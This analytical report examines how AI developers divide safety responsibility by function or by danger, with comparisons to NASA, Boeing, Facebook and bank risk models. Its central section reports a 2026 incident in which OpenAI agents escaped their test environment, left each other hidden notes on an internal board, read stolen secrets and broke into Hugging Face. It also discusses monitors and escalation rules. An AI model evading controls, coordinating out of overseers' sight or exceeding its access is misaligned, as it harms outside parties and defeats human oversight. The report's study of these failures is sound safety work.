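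On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded its preparedness team and said it had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget apologised for its original article in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team. TNW published the denial above its original article and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

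In all the accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers, and Scandinaro no longer oversees them together. He moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether a Preparedness team still exists around or beneath these leaders.

That disagreement affects how to classify the design. If the team still exists, the leaders reflect a division by problem within OpenAI's single team for catastrophic risks. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI has removed that team, and the same leaders reflect a division by problem across whatever teams now do the work.

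Either version resembles a move towards problem ownership. The three subjects match the three categories that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks, so someone who asks who is responsible for one of them, such as biological misuse, can now, at least in principle, get a person's name.

But a name beside a row doesn't show that a problem-focused unit exists. OpenAI hasn't said how many people work for each leader or what kinds of work they do. The "research leaders" could head full units, or they could just as well study what models can do in biology or hacking and pass their results to a separate safeguards team. In that case the biology leader would run a specialised evaluation team, and the organisation would still be organised by function.

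A matrix is another possibility. How well it worked would depend on the leader's influence, as it did for the project managers Katz and Allen studied. OpenAI has not published anything that explains who would prevail if the biology leader wanted four more weeks of an evaluator's time and the head of evaluation had already promised it to another model.

The leaders' authority over releases is equally unclear. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on a model because of the model's cyber capabilities, but did not say who made the decision. The cyber leader may have made it, recommended it to the Safety Advisory Group, or only supplied the test results.

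The arrangement may not have been new. If Engadget is right that Scandinaro's departure was the only change, the three leaders must have been in place before the end of July, and the move towards problem ownership happened earlier, without an announcement. The Financial Times's account, however, suggests that the company reassigned responsibilities at the end of July. An outsider comparing OpenAI's performance before and after the change would not know which date to use.

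TNW gives a reasonable argument for splitting up a central team. Warnings can end up with such a team without anyone acting on them, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Putting the analysts beside the engineers who build the systems would help. However, this argument is for embedding safety staff, and it would apply equally to an evaluator who tested for every danger and worked beside the engineers. According to OpenAI's statement, the three leaders also report to the head of safety and not to whoever runs the product teams, which makes embedding less likely.

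The change may also have left gaps between the leaders' areas. With Scandinaro's post gone, Jain seems to be the most junior person whose job covers all three dangers, and she is also responsible for the rest of safety systems. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test could concern both the cyber leader and the self-improvement leader. Harmful manipulation, which appears in the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is missing from the statement. OpenAI may well have somebody working on it, but that person isn't one of the three leaders it named.

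### Google moves its responsibility teams towards the models and away again

Google has mostly moved whole teams between divisions. At the start of 2024, its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, was part of the compliance office in global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team had about 30 people and had completed more than 500 reviews in 2023. After its leader, Jen Gennai, left, Google transferred around 90 percent of the team to trust and safety, the division that combats abuse of its services, according to BTW Media.

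Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* describes a new AI Safety and Alignment organisation at DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's main models. Its leader was Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo. The organisation included an AGI safety team and also dealt with present harms such as bad medical advice. Unlike OpenAI at the time, DeepMind was putting present harms and longer-term dangers under one leader.

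In April 2024, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research into DeepMind. In a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, he wrote that they were moving "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was investing more in testing. He expected the two moves to make responsibility clearer and to strengthen the feedback between models, products and users.

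Google reversed part of this in August 2026, when it told staff that about 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility team would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Shortly before, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis had announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would oversee the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app.

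The team's work included testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studying the psychological effects of chatbots on their users. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that staff feared for the independence of their research and their ability to detect threats. They also expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

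Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams "closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform safety for its models and products. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) and Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) give much the same account, but they don't independently confirm it, because both trace back to one report by Erin Woo in the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the internal email.

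The two moves show the trade-off between keeping specialists together and keeping them near the work they assess. Google wanted responsibility staff close to the people who build models in 2024, then close to other responsibility staff in 2026. Both aims are sensible, and under Allen's framework the choice depends on which group supplies the knowledge that changes fastest. Someone who studies how chatbots affect lonely people might get that knowledge from other social scientists, while someone who tests whether a new Gemini model can help make a nerve agent is much more likely to get it from the Gemini developers.

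Neither move organised Google by problem. The 90 people stayed together, but other parts of the company do the other jobs concerned with biological weapons. Engineers train the model to refuse, and a DeepMind forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). If the forum kept that role after September, the biology row is now split between DeepMind and global affairs at the point where test results have to reach the people who repair and release the model. Under Thompson's rule, this is one of the worst places for a boundary, because a failed test sends work back and forth across it.

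The harm could still be small. Google might give the testers full access to early models and a regular place in the launch forum, and shared software makes distance matter less than it did for Allen's engineers. The staff made their predictions before the new arrangement had produced any results, but they knew best how much they relied on informal contact with developers.

### Anthropic and Meta

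Anthropic's safety work combines the two designs. Its Safeguards team deals with misuse of the company's Claude models. In August 2025 the company said the team brought together specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the rules for using Claude, advise on its training, test it before release, and watch for abuse afterwards.

That covers most of the columns, so Safeguards has the mix of skills that a problem-focused unit needs. But its subject is much wider. Misuse includes romance scams, election interference and nerve agents, which have little in common apart from a user with bad intentions. By Sparrow's standard, Safeguards would have to find much smaller problems within misuse before it could solve them.

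Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is closer to a functional team. It investigates what new models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so it covers threat modelling and evaluation for several dangers. Anthropic's alignment researchers study whether a model might deceive people or pursue unintended aims. They concentrate on one broad danger, much as Superalignment did, and many of them do research not tied to a particular release.

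Work on biological risk involves several groups. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As a precaution, it applied stricter protections, including filters aimed at a narrow set of questions about such weapons. Testers had to produce the evidence, engineers had to have the filters ready, and executives had to decide that the evidence justified using them. Anthropic's safety policy makes one senior person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company carries out the policy, so someone was responsible for connecting the groups' work even though no single group did all of it.

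In March 2026 Anthropic placed the Frontier Red Team in the new Anthropic Institute, along with its researchers on the economy and on AI's effects on society. The institute studies the challenges that powerful AI will create and shares its findings with the public. As at Google, people who test for dangerous capabilities now share a division with colleagues whose work is directed outside the company, which raises the same question of how easily their results reach the people who train the models. Unlike Google's testers, who joined a division responsible for lobbying, Anthropic's are in a research group.

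Meta dispersed its safety specialists earlier and more completely. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, whose staff had worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. Most moved to the generative AI products team and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

Nominally this is embedding, and it had the same appeal as Google's move to DeepMind a few months later, because it would put specialists near the people who make product decisions. It also removed the manager whose main interest was responsible AI. After a few months on a product team, a fairness specialist may find that most requests are for help with the product. Meta has since regrouped its AI work, creating Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so the 2023 arrangement is a poor guide to where such specialists work now.

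### Frameworks divided by danger, work divided by function

All four companies have published frameworks for severe risks, and all four frameworks are organised by danger.

| Developer | Dangers in its framework | How it has grouped or described the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | By function in 2025, with leaders for each danger by August 2026 |
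| Google | Includes cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation | Seven layers, mostly kinds of work such as testing and mitigation |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Safeguards, red team and alignment groups |
| Meta (2025 version) | Cyber; chemical and biological | Specialists moved into product and infrastructure teams in 2023 |

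Google is the clearest example of the mismatch. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections, with separate thresholds for manipulation and cyberattacks. But Google describes its AI governance by function, starting with research and then covering policies, testing, mitigation, launch review, monitoring and governance forums. One of its testing teams, the Content Adversarial Red Team, is plainly functional because it applies one skill to many dangers. In 2025 it completed more than 350 exercises on subjects that included child safety and several kinds of media.

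The seven headings describe types of work and may not match the departments exactly. Google also has researchers who specialise in particular risk areas, such as cybersecurity, but the report doesn't describe any unit that handles one area from threat modelling through to incident response.

It makes sense to organise frameworks by danger because a company can't set one threshold for "dangerous capability". Testing whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen is very different from testing whether it can break into a network. Separate thresholds take little work to write and don't require anyone to change jobs, but giving each danger its own evaluators and engineers is much more expensive.

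Because frameworks and staff are organised differently, someone has to collect the evidence on each danger from several teams. The Safety Advisory Group did this at OpenAI in 2025, and at Google DeepMind the launch forum reviews models before release. Such bodies can work well when a release is near, because everyone has a deadline and the framework sets out which questions they must answer.

Between releases, the teams have less reason to work together. Monitoring staff may notice that users have found a new way to get help with a toxin, and the threat modellers may not hear about it until they prepare for the next model. A committee could prevent this by reviewing each danger every month, whether or not a release is due. A biology leader of the kind OpenAI described in August 2026 could also prevent it, if the job includes following the danger after release and the monitoring staff have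 to answer the leader's questions.

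## What did the 2026 Hugging Face incident reveal about divided responsibility at OpenAI?

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had seen related warning signs since late May, but nobody connected them in time. The company later published dates for much of what its staff noticed and did, so this is one of the few failures at a frontier developer that outsiders can follow step by step.

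### From the first sighting to containment

The warning signs included agents (models that work through a task by themselves) reaching the internet without permission. Agents meant to work alone had also begun using an internal software service to leave each other notes. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who was involved | What they knew | What they did |
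|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet | Not published |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking test were using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Responders and the leaders of incident response | After an outage on 4 July, responders found that someone had taken over the software service; the leaders didn't know about the message board | Took the service offline, removed credentials and rebuilt it |
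| 7 July | Not published | Not published | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Staff acting for OpenAI as a Hugging Face customer | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | Asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Responders | A new alert led back to the same hacking test | Began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Responders | Hugging Face's evidence matched their own | Told Hugging Face and contained the activity |

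The incident was contained on 20 July, about 55 days after the first sighting. The count is approximate because OpenAI dates the sighting only to "around" 26 May and responders began stopping test runs on 19 July. The repairs of 5 and 6 July had also partly contained the incident, because rebuilding the service cleared the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents had set up a new board by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

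The restart on 7 July probably mattered more than the advice on 27 June. The runs that attacked Hugging Face started on or after 7 July, so stopping the June run would have prevented the attack only if it had also led staff to postpone or redesign the later ones. On 5 and 6 July, responders took the compromised service offline, revoked credentials and told the manufacturer about the flaw, as security staff normally would. This closed one way out, but OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour implied for alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. It had not found out why the models kept looking for ways out.

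The enquiry on 17 July shows how little OpenAI knew by then. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the breach. In the meantime, it had contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim.

The table leaves out every alert that turned out to be harmless, so the warnings may look more obvious than they were at the time. OpenAI hasn't published how many other alerts its on-call staff handled in June. If they cleared dozens of strange but harmless ones that month, their advice on 27 June was more reasonable than it looks now.

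### What the outside inquiry covered

Nearly all of this timeline comes from OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, conducted an outside inquiry, but it covered the agents and not the staff. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and how they worked together. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

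OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the first sighting and the final response. The period includes the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but none of the seven questions concerned staff decisions, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents and sometimes took a while to catch the agents' mistakes. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR says the text points out every removal that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that some of its drafting and editing judgements reflected a worry about discouraging other companies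 from inviting outsiders in.

These limits only slightly weaken the findings about how the agents cooperated, but they matter much more for questions about organisation, because METR did not see the technical report before publication or check its claims. If someone at OpenAI had asked to stop the tests in June and the company had left that out of its account, the outside inquiry would probably not have revealed it.

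### Silos, escalation rules and pressure

A delay like this could have come from silos between functions, weak rules about when to escalate a warning, or pressure to keep the tests running. The published evidence points most strongly to weak rules, but it doesn't rule out the other two causes.

The late-May sighting fits the silo explanation. One team saw the message board and the internet access, but almost six weeks later the leaders of incident response didn't know the board existed. OpenAI hasn't identified the team or said whom it told. If it was a research team, the warning may not have reached security, but if it was a security team, the warning was lost within a single function.

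Silos between functions explain the events of 27 June less well. On-call responders identified the message board that day, but the leaders responsible for detection and response were still unaware of it eight days later. Both groups belonged to incident response, so the information seems to have got lost between shifts or between ranks. A cyber unit would also have on-call staff and leaders, so it could lose a warning in the same way.

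Functional boundaries may still have affected how staff interpreted what they saw. OpenAI concluded that recognising such behaviour can require people from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. (Post-training is the stage of development that shapes much of a model's behaviour.) An alignment researcher who heard on 27 June that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages might have been more worried than a security engineer who had traced a suspicious scan to a hacking test. This is a good reason to have several kinds of specialist look at a warning, but they don't need to share a manager to do that, and a phone call might have been enough.

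The evidence for weak escalation rules is more direct. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. It also says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". On 27 June the responders knew which test was involved and roughly what the agents were doing, but they apparently had no rule requiring them to stop it. Because the test was designed to measure hacking, they also had an innocent explanation for signs of hacking.

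It's also unclear who could have stopped the test. The responders "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests the decision may have belonged to someone else. OpenAI later promised to clarify decision rights for such incidents, so the staff involved may not have known who could make the decision.

The evidence that pressure played a role is mostly circumstantial. OpenAI restarted the tests the day after the repairs, and Mark Chen's July memo described much faster training and less time between releases. But people who thought they had fixed an ordinary security flaw would also have restarted quickly. After the breach became public, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, despite what it called significant cost and delays. This shows that it would stop work for a danger it recognised, but it is weaker evidence of how it would have treated a private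 warning in June, when stopping would have been harder to justify to colleagues.

Testing this explanation requires knowing what staff were thinking, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Messages showing that someone asked for a pause and a manager refused would be strong evidence of pressure. If the messages showed that nobody thought to ask, weak rules or a lack of expertise would be more likely.

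Government investigators may eventually obtain such messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. A Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission are also investigating. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that these inquiries should examine management's decisions as well as the models' behaviour, because investigators could otherwise help the company build its defence.

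Better organisation might have shortened the incident, but OpenAI might have prevented it with better security. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, attributes such incidents to both insufficient controls and models that improved faster than expected. The article also reports that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of them. With a properly sealed test environment, OpenAI would have depended much less on anyone passing on a warning.

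### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI said that new kinds of agent behaviour "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It planned to centralise its response process and add a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol's main parts correspond fairly closely to where the earlier process failed.

| Planned change | When it might have helped |
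|---|---|
| A common route for triaging reports from staff and automated monitors | Late May, when a team saw the first signs |
| Severity levels that require escalation, with a set response for each | 27 June, when on-call staff used their own judgement |
| A list of the teams that must join a response | 5 July, when leaders missed the significance of the agents' communication |
| Clear decision rights over pausing, isolating and restarting work | 27 June and 7 July |

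The possible triggers OpenAI lists include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders had found evidence of both by 27 June. Under the new protocol they would presumably have had to tell someone more senior, even if they thought the test was harmless.

The company also set a 30-minute limit for assessing the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default that apparently applied in June, when responders needed a reason to stop a test.

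The events of 19 July give a rough idea of what pausing a test 30 minutes after a severe alert could achieve. An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the hacking test until 17:37. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before that. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that responders could have found the right test to stop, but they connected the alert to the test only later.

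Faster alerts wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because staff also lacked a reliable way to decide what to do about the activity they saw. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had seen related activity 46 days before the breach, in late May, and again 14 days before it.

A rule that favours stopping also has drawbacks. Suppose the monitors produce 40 severe alerts a month and staff can't rule out ten of them within half an hour. The company would pause ten pieces of work a month, some unnecessarily, and researchers would have good reason to ask for a higher threshold. Pressure to keep work running could then influence the threshold, even if nobody ever overrules a responder.

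Some questions about responsibility remain. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May, describes both a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan and a plan for AI safety incidents. Unless the central process covers both, somebody still has to decide which plan applies, and that would have been hard to decide for the Hugging Face incident. The August documents also don't identify who holds the new decision rights, so an outsider can't tell whether a security engineer may stop a training run when the research leader in charge of it objects.

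OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, separately from the technical investigation. It isn't clear whether the company has published the result. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes a September update that mentions a continuing review, but that review is about what the models did in the past and whom they affected.

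OpenAI has, however, announced further changes. Fried and Sabin report that since September any employee may refer suspected misbehaviour to the safety and alignment teams, and employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. The company is due to publish simple cases within six business days. The team that saw the first signs in May might have used this procedure to report them, though it is designed for disclosure, not emergency response. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave guidelines on operations and on investigating misalignment incidents.

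In June, the problem was that nobody gave the instruction to stop the model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which has a section on incident response and disclosure.

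### Would a problem-focused unit have noticed?

A cyber unit with its own testers, monitoring staff and incident responders could plausibly have done better from 27 June. The responders who found the message board would have worked with the people running the hacking test, under a leader responsible for both groups. That leader would have had a good chance of hearing about the board before deciding whether to restart the tests on 7 July.

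The May activity would have been easier for such a unit to miss, because it didn't begin in a hacking test. The first message on the board came from an agent in training that needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. Another early attempt to reach the internet came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. A unit responsible for cyberattack would have little reason to monitor work on proteins or spreadsheets, and a biology unit watching for models that help with weapons would have no particular reason to worry about a missing file.

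Even a unit that saw the activity might have misclassified it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In a company organised by problem, the cyber unit might have patched the flaw and recorded that the model was good at hacking. An alignment unit would have been more interested in why the agents kept cheating, but it might never have heard about them, because another unit was responsible for hacking tests. Both units would have done their own jobs competently, but neither would have examined the connection between the two problems.

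The *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how easily this could happen. It defines cyber offence largely as helping malicious actors or making their attacks more damaging, while loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls. The Hugging Face incident involved a serious cyberattack with no malicious person behind it, so it belonged partly to both categories.

The number of such overlaps grows quickly as a company divides its problems more finely. The framework's four categories form six pairs. An incident could involve both categories in any pair, and the two units responsible might each leave it to the other. Ten narrower problems would form 45 pairs. Most pairs may never cause trouble, but a company can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

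Loss of control already existed as a category on paper, and a problem unit dedicated to it would have been well placed to catch the incident if it had been well staffed and had access to every test. But the unit would have had to watch agents in training runs, hacking tests and everyday internal use, whatever the subject, which would have made it close to a functional monitoring team with a narrower purpose. It would also have needed specialists from other units to explain what it saw, so OpenAI would still have needed rules about whom to call and who decides.

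A clear advantage of a permanent unit is that it wouldn't need a planned release to bring people together. The model that drove most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch decision forced anyone to collect evidence about it. European law has a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies only after a company has put a model on the market. Inside OpenAI, regular committee reviews could fill the gap without a permanent unit if they covered internal tests.

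The change to the Preparedness team that the Financial Times reported came at the end of July, after the incident was contained, so the incident can't count against it. The incident isn't clear evidence against functional organisation either. If the leaders for cyber, biology and self-improvement were already in place, as OpenAI's denial seems to imply, the company had partly divided responsibility by problem during the incident. The incident may also have prompted some of the later changes. OpenAI paused training, expanded monitoring and rewrote its escalation rules at around the same time, so a better record after July would not show that the new leaders were the reason.

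## Can problem-focused safety staff still delay or stop a release?

A biology unit that works beside the people training a model will hear early if the model starts giving useful advice about pathogens. But the unit may also depend on those people for computing time, information and promotions, and they usually want to release the model. The Next Web reported that critics of OpenAI's merger of safety and research raised this objection.

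The usual argument against a separate safety team is that it may be free to object to a release but know too little to do so. Staff can also end up with neither the freedom nor the knowledge to object. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, Google's responsibility staff feared this when the company moved them to global affairs.

Some invented numbers show how the ability to find problems interacts with the authority to delay a release. Suppose a unit close to the developers finds 80 percent of the serious problems in new models, but managers delay the release for only half of those. It stops 40 percent of the bad releases. A distant team finds only 40 percent of the problems but gets a delay for 90 percent of them, so it stops 36 percent. If the close unit reported everything it found to a body with the distant team's authority, together they would stop 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. But this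 depends on honest reporting, and if the unit passed on only 56 percent of what it found, the result would fall back to about 40 percent.

A biology unit contains both the engineers who build the filters and the evaluators who test them, and its head is answerable for the result. Even without commercial pressure, an evaluator who reports that the filters fail is criticising close colleagues and damaging the boss's record. Functional teams keep builders and testers apart, although both may still report to the same executive.

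### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers never obtained any. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's safety staff had attended the important meetings but said little. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its money and couldn't do its own detailed analyses, so its staff had to either approve the programme's work or argue in committee against people who nearly always knew more.

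The engineers who were worried about the foam knew more but had little authority. The normal rule required proof that the shuttle was safe, but managers expected the engineers to prove it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the pictures.

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI's Superalignment team had been "struggling for compute". The team had a well-defined problem and OpenAI's chief scientist co-led it, but other people controlled the compute it needed.

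The accident board called for an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. People with technical expertise would then have the right to decide, because the programme could no longer waive its own requirements.

One of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks launches for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a rocket from design to post-flight review, and they have their own laboratories. The board reported that 2.9 percent of the launches the corporation checked failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial ones. Military and commercial launches differ in other ways, so the checking may explain only part of the gap. But the example shows that independent staff can be informed if they are funded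 to do their own analysis from the start.

NASA later ran its technical authority through the engineering departments of its field centres, outside the programmes' chain of command. In June 2006, in an early test of the new arrangements, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might still come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He accepted some risk to the shuttle but argued that if foam damaged it, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station.

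The flight went well, but that does little to settle who was right, because a launch with a one in 50 chance of disaster goes well 49 times out of 50. Unlike in 2003, the objection reached the person in charge, who had to explain publicly why the launch was going ahead. The two officials got a hearing because they were independent, but they had no power to veto the launch.

### Boeing moves its engineers

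Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A committee of Boeing's board then examined how the company designed aircraft. Engineers had reported mainly to the managers of their aircraft programmes, who were also responsible for cost and schedule. In September 2019 Boeing announced that engineers would instead report to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive.

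Boeing responded to a safety failure by strengthening its functional organisation. The case is mainly a warning about embedding safety staff in product teams, rather than about problem-focused units, because an aircraft programme is organised around a product. Its manager succeeds by delivering aircraft, while the head of a biology unit succeeds if less misuse gets through. The warning would apply to a biology unit that reported to the executive in charge of launches, but much less to one that reported to a head of safety.

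The change seems to have helped somewhat. US law lets some Boeing employees approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a 2016 company survey, described in the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, an expert panel reviewing Boeing for the FAA found that restructuring had reduced the opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them. But managers could still punish them through salaries and layoff rankings.

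A developer can separate control over pay from control over daily work, as happened in some of the research projects that Katz and Allen studied. An evaluator could work in the biology unit every day while the head of evaluation decided on their raises. The head of biology would then have less power to penalise the evaluator for reporting an awkward finding. But this would not protect the evaluator from an executive who manages both heads.

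### Facebook's Civic Integrity team

Facebook's Civic Integrity team was closer to a problem-focused unit. It worked on election interference, political misinformation and other harms to public life. The company dissolved the team in December 2020, a month after the American presidential election.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager on the team, gave thousands of internal documents to journalists and regulators. In a 2021 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, she said the company had behaved as though the danger ended with the election. A crowd attacked the US Capitol weeks after the team was dissolved. Haugen stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough in keeping its service safe when it dissolved the team.

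Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president for integrity, replied that the team had joined a larger central one so that the company could apply methods developed for elections to other subjects, such as health. This is the usual argument for grouping specialists by skill, and it is reasonable in itself, because people who know how to find networks of fake accounts can use that knowledge on vaccine content as well as election content.

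The attack on the Capitol doesn't show that the reorganisation did harm, because Facebook had also switched off some temporary election measures and the rioters organised on other services too. Haugen's complaint is more persuasive as a point about who decides when a problem is over. A team's members may be the most likely to notice that the danger has continued, but they are also the least neutral about whether the company still needs them.

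Facebook's integrity staff had trouble getting changes approved even before the dissolution. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from Haugen's documents, that Facebook's ranking system favoured posts it predicted people would reshare widely, which helped misinformation and angry content spread. Facebook had already removed this advantage for posts about politics and health, and in April 2020 the staff proposed extending the change to other posts. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, resisted, and an internal memo recorded that Facebook wouldn't make the change if it significantly reduced interaction between users.

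These staff understood the product, had data and took their case to the top of the company, so closeness had worked as its supporters would expect. But the decision belonged to the chief executive, who was also responsible for growth. The staff's clear purpose and good access gave them a chance to persuade the chief executive, but no further power if they failed.

### Separating the owner of a risk from the people who check it

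Banks and other large companies often assign different people to manage a risk and to check how it is managed. Auditors call the usual arrangement the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers whose work creates the risk and who are responsible for controlling it. The second line is risk and compliance specialists who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its judgements. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

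Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Heads of research and product development would form the first line, risk management specialists the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett argues that writing down these roles would expose dangers that nobody covers, and that internal audit would give the board a source of information besides management.

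His argument is largely theoretical, and banks have had mixed experience with the model. In 2013, the British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, since risk officers often lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Two years later, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, found that second-line staff could lack both independence and expertise. The accident board had found the same two faults at NASA, so adding a second line of staff doesn't cure them.

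The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar division. Developers that sign the chapter agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The last column of the table shows one possible way to apply the code to biological misuse.

| Responsibility | Whom the code has in mind | For biological misuse |
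|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board's safety committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities that create the risk, such as a head of research, and managers below them | The head of research, with the biology unit managing the risk from day to day |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer | A group that checks the unit's tests and safeguards |
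| Assurance | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate | Auditors who examine whether the process worked |

The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, information and computing power. A company could meet the requirement with either functional teams or problem-focused units below the executives. OpenAI had this code, among other rules, in mind when it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

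The executive for support and monitoring must not also be responsible for research or product development, a restriction that affects mergers of research and safety. Under this rule, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety would be a suitable risk owner, but somebody else would have to do the monitoring if the research half of the job includes developing models.

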